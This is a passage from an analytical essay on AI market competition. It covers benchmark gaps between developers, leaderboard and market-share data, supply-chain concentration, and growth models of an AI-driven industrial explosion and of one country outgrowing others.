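| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

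On these numbers, two companies led in June, with a group of others five to eleven months behind. Google may have been closer than it looks, since its interval reaches up to 163. The intervals for Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI lie entirely below OpenAI's. The order will have changed since June, because developers have kept releasing models. Still, "many developers of similar strength" describes the trailing group better than the two leaders.

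### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a leading developer's abilities stay exclusive for at most as long as the best open-weight model lags behind the frontier. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January.

For each day in the period, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

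That rule is generous, because a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore a low estimate, and six or seven is closer to what most people would mean by "behind".

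Even that may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often reach open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions secret, and that a host that runs a model badly exaggerates the gap. On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

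A different index gives a shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open-weight model to the first closed model that reached its score on the Intelligence Index, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, the same method matches GLM-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. Since changing the index roughly doubles the lag for a single model, a difference of a month or two is weak evidence.

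The trend in the open-weight lag matters more for the rivalry claim. Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months, slightly less than the four months it found for 2026. On this measure, open-weight models are keeping up with the leading models but not narrowing the gap.

According to Epoch AI figures from around the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In the June 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came out six months after the first American model to score at least as high, which is consistent with those figures.

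The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap are largely the same, because the strongest open-weight models in that table come from Chinese companies. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025 and scores 12 points below GLM-5.2. Treating the two gaps as separate evidence of strong competition behind the leaders would count the same companies twice.

A seven-month lead makes the leader about 3.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every four months, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every month, according to the exponential formula in the theory section.

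### A model of competition on leaderboards

Benchmarks and leaderboards also affect what developers build, since everyone can see what earns a high rank. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask whether this pressure makes models more alike. Models could be alike in overall strength, or in which tasks they do well and badly. Raman and colleagues call the second kind of similarity monoculture.

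They treat the leaderboard as a contest. Each developer decides how much to invest and how to divide the money between capabilities such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns investment into capability. When two models meet in a category, the chance that one of them wins depends on the difference between their capabilities in it. A developer's payoff is

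(average chance of beating each rival, weighted by category) − (cost of investment).

Raman and colleagues then look for equilibria, which are sets of plans where no developer would gain by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which both build the same profile. Small differences in their production functions lead to small differences in the models, as long as the equilibrium is stable.

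Developers with different strengths can end up specialising. In one of the paper's examples, two capabilities count equally, and each developer gets four times as much as its rival from investing in one capability and a quarter as much from investing in the other. In one equilibrium, each developer invests only in the capability where it has the advantage.

Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In another example, the second capability carries 65% of the weight. One developer can improve it mainly through one type of investment, and its rival mainly through another. They spend their money on entirely different things, but their models end up with almost identical profiles because the leaderboard rewards both for the same result.

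The paper also gives two conditions under which gaps in overall strength between developers vanish in the long run: returns eventually diminish to nothing, and trailing developers keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. The second condition resembles the copying rate in the theory section. Together, the two conditions come close to assuming that the gaps vanish.

More importantly, the production function depends only on what a developer has invested, so having a better AI model doesn't help a developer build the next one. That simplification is reasonable for studying leaderboards, which was Raman and colleagues' aim. But it leaves out the software feedback loop, so their theoretical model can't be used as evidence against the argument for a single winner.

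### What votes and traffic show

Raman and colleagues used data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. Raman and colleagues' data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and they used the eight categories available throughout that period.

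To compare profiles, the researchers took each developer's best model and subtracted its overall strength and the general difficulty of each category. The remaining differences showed little sign of monoculture, since the average similarity between two developers was almost exactly what randomly shuffled results would produce. Some companies did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were strong at following instructions.

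Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, far more than coin flips would give. These specialisations first grew and later shrank.

The next analysis covers 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For every 10 points further the old model was behind the best rival in a category, the new one tended to improve by an extra 4.8 points there, which gives the catch-up coefficient of 0.48. Its standard error is about 0.12, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.25 to 0.7. The estimate was above zero for 10 of the 12 developers.

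Regression to the mean could create a false appearance of catching up, because a model with an unluckily low rating will seem far behind and its successor will seem to have closed the gap. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, but the estimate barely changed. They also split 116,257 individual votes into two random halves and computed every rating twice. Luck alone produced a coefficient of about 0.1, much too small to explain 0.48.

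The 0.48 estimate seems to reflect developers repairing whatever their last model was unusually bad at by the company's own standards, so it is not the copying rate that the theory section needed. If followers were chasing the leader, they should improve faster when the leader is stronger. Raman and colleagues tested this by separating a developer's own weakness from its best rival's strength. The developer's own weakness predicted improvement, while the rival's strength made no detectable difference (−0.08, standard error 0.12). A company could repair its weak spots for years while falling steadily further behind overall.

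Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall strength between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53%. The gap to the 20th-ranked model shrank by 61%, and to the 50th by 66%. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the narrowing isn't only due to a few companies releasing more models each.

Part of the fall in these gaps comes from the number of entrants. The 50th-best of 100 models is average, while the 50th-best of 400 is in the top eighth, so it will be closer to the leader even if the spread of quality is unchanged. Raman and colleagues are right to use the word "crowded". But the gap between the first few developers matters more to the rivalry claim than the gap to the 50th model, because many models can enter behind two front-runners without any overtaking them.

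They also examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many developers' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers used on OpenRouter grew 2.7 times, and the effective number of models grew 2.4 times. Models within 150 points of the top-ranked model on Arena handled 70% of the traffic.

These figures are weak evidence about the market as a whole. Raman and colleagues note that OpenRouter carries only a subset of AI use and that software chooses the model for some requests. Its customers have also picked a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably among the least locked-in. The shares are measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, so a cheap model that handles many simple requests can have a larger share than an expensive one that does the difficult work.

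### Can voters still tell?

Lower-ranked developers have moved much closer to the top in the Arena ratings. On the ECI, however, open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind, and the third-placed company trailed by about five months in June.

Ratings may be converging because voters can no longer tell the models apart. If both models answer a question correctly, the voter has to choose by style or guess, and the ratings move closer. Suppose the better model wins every vote on hard questions and half the votes on easy ones. If half of all questions are hard, it wins 75% of the votes and leads by 191 Elo points. If both models improve until only 10% of questions are hard for the weaker one, the better model wins 55% and its lead falls to 35 points. It still wins every vote on hard questions, and those questions may be the only ones that matter for research or security.

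Raman and colleagues don't list this among their limitations, though they warn that differences in ratings may not match differences in real use. Their published gaps are averages across the eight categories, and a breakdown by category would help to test this explanation. If voters were losing the ability to tell models apart, the gaps should have narrowed less for mathematics and hard prompts than for ordinary English conversation.

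Tests with answer keys avoid this problem as long as they stay hard. According to yaroslavvb, the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. But developers can train towards a known benchmark, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own index, and those who do it most will look closer to the frontier than they are.

There is good reason to think that Arena overstates how far developers' models have converged, and some reason to think that public benchmarks do too. Both errors would make the gaps between developers look smaller than they are, so a wider spread is more believable.

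### Users and money

Markets can be compared by their effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is then 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tracked the mobile apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, using worldwide data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%. By the end of the period, Gemini had about 12.5% and Claude about 0.5%, while Copilot, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Grok split the rest. The effective number of competitors, meaning the number of equal-sized apps that would give the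 same market concentration, rose from roughly 1.25 to 1.6.

More recent figures from the research firm Apptopia show a faster shift. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the shares of ChatGPT and Gemini among the top seven chatbot apps. The effective numbers below are ranges because the split among the other five apps is unknown:

| Daily users | ChatGPT | Gemini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
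| Worldwide, August 2025 | 73% | 9% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Worldwide, February 2026 | 57% | 25% | 2.4–2.5 |
| United States, February 2026 | 42% | 25% | 2.9–3.8 |

The two firms' estimates conflict. Apptopia put ChatGPT's share at 73% in August 2025, while Sensor Tower's data put it near 79% four months later. Each series is more reliable for the trend than for the level, and both indicate falling concentration. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a third measure, unique users across apps and the web, on which ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. But it also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps early that year.

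During the study by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT's market share fell, but its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million. The study tracked 15 major model launches and found that the total number of daily users grew around every one, by an average of 13.7% over 30 days. When OpenAI released o3, for instance, Claude's user base grew too. Cohen and colleagues say they can't show that the launches caused the growth, because the 30-day windows overlap and launches bring publicity. In a market that is tripling, most months will also show growth even without a launch.

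One in five AI users now uses more than one assistant, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). This supports Furman's view that switching is fairly easy for individuals, and makes it less likely that one app will dominate the market.

Revenue was distributed differently from users. ChatGPT's mobile app brought in over $9 million a day in December 2025. Claude earned 7.6 cents a day per user and Gemini less than 0.2 cents, so Claude's revenue was 61% higher than Gemini's with about one twenty-fifth of the users. Both earned far less than ChatGPT. Measured by revenue, the effective number of competitors among the three apps was about 1.1, which is close to a monopoly.

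App-store data give an incomplete picture of the AI business because they leave out contracts with companies and sales to programmers. Fortune names Anthropic's momentum with business customers as one of OpenAI's main problems. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, more than half of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation that March, although Anthropic had about 0.5% of app users. Google hardly needs revenue from Gemini, because the app protects an advertising business that brings in over $260 billion a year.

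Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn money from AI directly, which would put them at a disadvantage to Google if investors lost patience.

### Many developers, few suppliers

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which covers the whole supply chain, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and the price of using a model of given quality fell by nearly 80%, or about half each year.

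The price per token has fallen quickly, which rarely happens when firms have substantial market power. However, falling costs would lower prices even in a fairly concentrated market. The OECD also warns that customers may not end up paying less. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the total bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier has grown from two to eight in three years. A model is on this frontier if no model of the same quality is cheaper. That includes weak but very cheap models, so the eight developers are not necessarily close in capability. Models usually stay on the frontier for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

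There is much less competition further up the supply chain. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that AI runs on, which gives an effective number of about 1.2 competitors. Three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market that year. Some cloud providers also develop their own models, so they compete with their customers. The OECD worries that such companies could favour their own products or bundle them with services that people already use. It also mentions selective access to the most capable models, which would give large established companies another advantage.

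This is consistent with rivalry between developers, but it makes that rivalry more fragile than a count of 47 developers suggests. If most of them depend on the same chip company and a few cloud providers, a shortage, an export ban or a supplier's decision to keep its best hardware for itself could quickly reduce the number of competitors. Open-weight models give some protection, but running them still takes chips.

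### If research speeds up

These measurements cover only models that are on sale or available for testing, during a period when people did most of the research. Within those limits, they support a modest version of the rivalry claim, that no developer has kept a large lead for long since GPT-4 and the followers have stayed within about a year of the leader.

Market and benchmark data can't rule out a software feedback loop, because the loop would start inside a company and affect its unreleased models first. Anthropic's partners, for example, were using Claude Mythos Preview before its public release. The loop wouldn't have to be dramatic to change the standings. Suppose AI doubled one developer's rate of progress from 14 to 28 index points a year, and its rivals needed six months to do the same. The developer would gain 7 points on them, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google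 in June 2026. As in Kokotajlo's argument, the gap would stop growing once the rivals matched the developer's speed, unless the developer had sped up again by then.

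## Growth models of the robot stage: why later, how fast, and who gains

A developer far ahead in software would still need mines, power stations and factories to turn its lead into goods or weapons, and other people own nearly all of them. The speed of the robot stage therefore matters to the rivalry claim as well as the order claim. No economy has ever run without workers, so the growth models extrapolate from today's factories, wages and learning curves to an economy in which machines do all the work.

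### Why robots might come second

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give several reasons in *The Industrial Explosion* for expecting AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. The cognitive tasks that matter most early on, such as AI research, are less varied than physical tasks. There is also far more data on how people do them, because office work produces documents and meeting notes, while recording physical work is expensive. And virtual tasks avoid physical complications such as jammed parts and wet floors.

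They also expect the physical side to grow more slowly once it starts. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but even if somebody perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would need years to build the first few million.

Their other argument for slower growth is weaker. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for algorithms. These figures overlap, and the fast end of the robot range comes from a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently been falling by 40% a year.

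*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the AI industry. Besides the software feedback loop, it describes a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software first, then chip design, then chip production.

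They expect chip design to be automated later than programming, even though it is nearly as virtual. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so there is less data to train on, and testing a new process takes physical experiments. On this account, scarce data and slow feedback delay automation. Physical work usually has both problems, which fits Huang's point about training without a human in the loop.

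In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects robotics to advance together with language models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Language models can increasingly handle a robot's high-level control, and similar training on recordings of people steering robots remotely produces the fine movements.

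He doesn't think robot hardware is the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work through crude hardware, a sufficiently good AI should be able to as well.

That is a good argument about ability, but the claim about order concerns when AI *transforms* each kind of work. AI could transform programming and research years before it could do *every* remote job. Even after AGI, Binder himself expects robot production to take a few years to rise from near zero to tens of millions. So the two camps disagree more about robot skill than about when robots would change the economy.

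Tamay Besiroglu, who previously helped run Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, objects to accounts of AI transformation that centre on cognition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Physical power increased drastically then, but it was one change among many. If AI is similar, many parts of the economy might change at once, with no clear boundary between a thinking stage and a robot stage.

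It is also possible that intelligence itself needs a body. An AI that has never pushed or dropped anything might know the physical world only second-hand and keep failing at work that requires first-hand knowledge. Robots would then have to develop before the software, or at least alongside it. This is hard to believe for cognitive work in general, since systems that learned largely from text now produce original proofs of open mathematical problems, but it is more plausible for particular desk jobs, such as designing an engine that a mechanic can reach into. Those jobs might have to wait for robots, while most programming would not.

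### Human hands, robot factories, tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three steps, and the first one needs no new robots. In *AI-directed human labour*, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do, advises them in real time and coordinates whole projects. To estimate the gain in physical output, Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors:

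- More productive workers, about 2. The best workers in a firm produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run organisations, about 3. Studies suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- More manual workers, about 2, as AI takes over desk jobs and their former holders move to physical ones.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. According to the summary in its forum version, this could happen within a few years.

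Ten looks high. The low ends of the first two ranges, 1.5 and 1.7, give a product of about 5. The factors also overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Doubling a factory's workforce doubles its output only if the factory has enough machines and materials for the new workers or can add a shift.

Even a fivefold increase would be enormous, though, and it would complicate the claim about the order of the stages. Physical production would change dramatically while people still did most of the physical work, so anyone watching for the second stage by counting robots would miss it.

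In the second step, *fully autonomous robot factories*, machines take over the manual work as well. A set of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce everything in the set, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many early robots may look human, because existing equipment fits human bodies, but later ones needn't.

The third step is *nanotechnology*, in which tiny machines build a very wide range of structures. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones. Under ideal conditions a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double. These animals show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but not that it could build a power station. Davidson and Hadshar concede that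 fruit flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

### How long a doubling takes

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robot population would take to double, assuming that AI can control machines as well as people can but physical technology is no better than today's.

One way is to ask how long factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They print both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) Dividing capital by yearly value added gives

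5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

If each new factory starts contributing at once, growth compounds and the doubling time falls to about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out every year, the doubling time rises to about 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time from two years to between six months and one year. Their figure leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total, but they expect round-the-clock operation to make up for it. They conclude that a doubling would take a year or less.

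Their other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times the hours, and they assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive per hour. Its work is therefore worth 6 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

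They adjust the five-month estimate for the cost of building factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, somebody has to pay for a whole new factory within one year, which multiplies that part of the cost by ten. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour might then halve construction costs, which would lower the estimate to about a year.

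Other versions of this calculation all value a robot's work at about $250,000 a year and differ mainly in the price of the robot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also assumes $100,000 and gets a payback time of under six months. Binder assumes $30,000 and gets six weeks.

That valuation is the weak point, because it uses wages from a world where labour is scarce. The thousandth robot in a town might earn several times a human wage, but the millionth would have to compete with all the others for the same machines and materials. A short payback time is a good reason to expect a rush of investment, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the whole stock can keep doubling. Davidson and Hadshar sensibly give this method less weight than the factory one.

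The factory method is incomplete too, because it leaves out the capital needed by the industries that supply manufacturers with electricity and ore. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes these industries by using input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

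Suppose, for example, that an economy has only one industry. Each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of capital and uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of worn-out equipment. The remaining 45 cents can become new capital, so the economy can grow by 45% a year. With about 400 industries, modelers also have to find the right mix of output, because a shortage of steel would leave the machine-tool makers idle. John von Neumann worked out how to do this in the 1930s.

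Binder's central result is a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the machines run. This assumes the owners reinvest everything. If people consume part of the output, his illustrative doubling times are 1.2 to 2.2 years. He gets comparable results for other rich countries.

These speeds apply to an economy that has already reorganized around heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then another two to double again.

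Davidson and Hadshar are less consistent about the starting speed. In the main text, they say the first robot doublings would take "on the order of a year". In the appendix meant to support this, they conclude "a few years", then return to about one year a page later. Binder's transition could reconcile the two, since the first doubling of the whole economy would take a few years and later ones about a year, but Davidson and Hadshar don't give this explanation.

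The estimates all assume full automation, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the EA Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely one is, which seems right. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, and input-output tables can't settle whether they are.

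### How quickly the doublings could shorten

If robots become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at *experience curves*, which show how much the cost of a product falls as producers make more of it. Halving the cost takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries and 2 to 10 in energy industries. In the economy as a whole, it takes about 3 doublings of cumulative research spending, which is used there instead of units made. They settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings.

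This number has a huge effect on the timetable. Let the first doubling take T years, and let the doubling time halve after every n doublings. The whole acceleration then takes

n × (T + T/2 + T/4 + …) = 2nT years.

On paper, the doubling time shrinks to nothing by then. In reality, growth would reach some physical limit first.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time (n) | First doubling takes one year | First doubling takes three years |
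|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 18 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 30 years |

So it matters a lot whether the initial doubling time is "a year" or "a few years". With n = 3 and an initial doubling time of one year, the number of robots grows about 4,000-fold in 5.6 years, and the doubling time falls to about three weeks. With an initial doubling time of three years, the same growth takes 17 years, which leaves governments much more time to react.

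The fastest row is probably too optimistic. It matches a claim by the investment firm ARK Invest that robot costs halve with every doubling of production, but Davidson and Hadshar found no raw data behind that claim. More importantly, cheaper robots alone would not speed up growth much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots and computer chips are such a small part of the capital stock that even free labour would raise the growth rate only slightly. Growth accelerates when factories, power stations and mines get cheaper too, so the learning rate of heavy industry matters more than that of robots. This suggests an n of three or higher. Davidson and Hadshar mention this problem as a caveat, but their headline range doesn't reflect it.

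However, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that superintelligent engineers would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. This is plausible, but we can't test it using historical curves.

### What could get in the way

Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy. In the model, this adds about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months.

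Later doublings are harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar power, which would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated deposits contain about a third of that. They suggest that better technology might extract copper from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.006%. But according to Binder's appendix on minerals, below roughly 0.1% the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock, and the energy needed to extract them jumps by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times. Replacing copper with aluminium is a better solution, because aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and an aluminium-wound motor is only about 1.3 times as large as a copper one.

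Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined more efficiently. People usually had decades to do this. If the economy doubled every year, there would be far less time, though many more minds would be working on the problem.

*Energy.* Binder expects oil to be the resource that runs short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Running everything on solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out, and the author agreed, that four hours of battery storage isn't enough for reliable solar power, so the doubling time could be somewhat longer.

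*Chips.* Another reader argued that it would be hard to double the production of advanced computer chips every year, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. That addresses the cost of chips but not the lead times, because a part worth 1% of a machine can still delay the whole machine. The author admitted that he hadn't studied the bottleneck in detail. It deserves more study, especially as chips are also where a few companies could most easily obstruct everyone else.

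Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* already includes an average delay of six months for structures. To illustrate slower construction, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling in about two and a half years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the same question using past factory build-outs and the supply of components for different kinds of robot.

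Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, displaced workers could move to the remaining task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The argument holds as long as those workers can learn the remaining task. Most of them couldn't learn chip engineering, for example, at least not quickly.

A country might choose to forbid most of this. Binder replies, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that a rival would then grow much faster, so some country would eventually allow it. The interview notes to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* also describe restraint as unstable under competition.

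The reply is persuasive that an industrial explosion would start somewhere, but less persuasive about how soon it would affect other countries. If a permissive country began with 1% of world output and doubled its production every year, it would need almost seven years to match the world's present production. Meanwhile, it would also have to import chips and machinery, so other countries would have time to join in or cut it off.

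### Which feedback loop spreads power

The robot stage could strengthen or weaken the rivalry between developers. Davidson and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how many of the three feedback loops are needed for AI progress to take off. They call the rapid progress that follows an "intelligence explosion".

| Loops needed | Who controls progress | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
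| Software | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | about 50% |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | about 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus owners of mines, construction and energy, including in China and the Gulf states | about 90% |

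The percentages are very rough and don't account for regulation or war. They are the chance that progress keeps speeding up after the work in question is fully automated, and don't cover when that will happen.

If software improvements alone are enough to speed up AI progress, a developer needs nothing from others except electricity. Each round of the loop takes only months, and Davidson and colleagues think power could end up in one country or even one company. If progress also requires new chip factories, each round takes years and involves many firms in many countries, any of which can bargain for a share or refuse to cooperate.

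This is a good reason to expect more diversity from a slow, physical transformation than from a fast, digital one. But the loops can follow one another. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, a large software explosion happens first and then shortens the delays in chip design and production. The winner of the software race would enter the robot stage with AIs that were the best engineers and managers in the world. Its suppliers would still own their factories, but they might have less bargaining power because the winner could soon do without them.

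The countries that gain from a physical transformation may also differ from those that led in software. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian governments could have an advantage because they can force their citizens to save more and can approve new industry quickly. The notes to Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raise the possibility that such governments could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance.

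*The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates how much saving matters with two countries that start out equal and could both grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A democracy could reasonably choose to spend half of its robot output on houses and hospitals, but it would quickly fall behind a country that reinvested everything.

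Spreading power among countries also doesn't spread it among the people in them. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Binder worries that a government with robot factories would need neither, much as some rulers with oil revenue can already ignore their citizens. A world of 20 such states would count as sustained diversity, though most people in it might have no political power.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

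Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) discusses how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until all other countries were economically irrelevant.

As with rival developers, exponential growth at equal rates would leave the ratio between two countries' outputs unchanged. Forethought expects growth to become faster than exponential once output can buy more labour in the form of AI and robots, and illustrates this with the formula

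Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Output goes to infinity at t = 1 / (kY₀), so an economy that starts twice as large gets there in half the time. Before then, the larger country's share of the total approaches 100%.

Trade is an obvious problem for this argument. Countries that trade freely behave more like one economy, so if the United States tried to go it alone with 25% of world output, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that. The United States might get there by itself if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. (America's 25% can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's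 did, its share would be about 73%.)

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, could not easily produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A government might accept that loss if output was about to start doubling every few months, or it might separate its economy gradually. Threatening to break off trade could also be enough to win a favourable deal.

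The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is copying. How long rivals take to follow makes an enormous difference, even with plain exponential growth. Suppose that a country with 25% of world output starts doubling every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's starts at 1/3 and is multiplied by 2 / 1.03 each year, so it reaches 90% of the world total after about five years. If the rest of the world starts doubling at the same speed after a delay, the leader's share stops rising:

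| Delay before the rest follow | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 56% |
| 3 years | 71% |
| 5 years | 90% |

A one-year head start makes the leader richer but still leaves it in the minority. The leader gains a majority, the threshold Forethought cares about, with a head start of more than about 20 months.

If the doublings get shorter, even a one-year lead can be enough. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, and the rest of the world follows the same schedule one year later. After five and a quarter years, the leader has doubled its output nine times and the others have doubled theirs five and a half times. The leader then has 79% of world output, and its share is still rising. Here too, a fixed delay gives the leader a larger advantage when growth is faster, as Kokotajlo argued about software.

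Forethought expects the delay to be short by default, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would then be built in German factories. Even a company that refused to sell abroad would find it hard to stop others from buying one of its robots and taking it apart.

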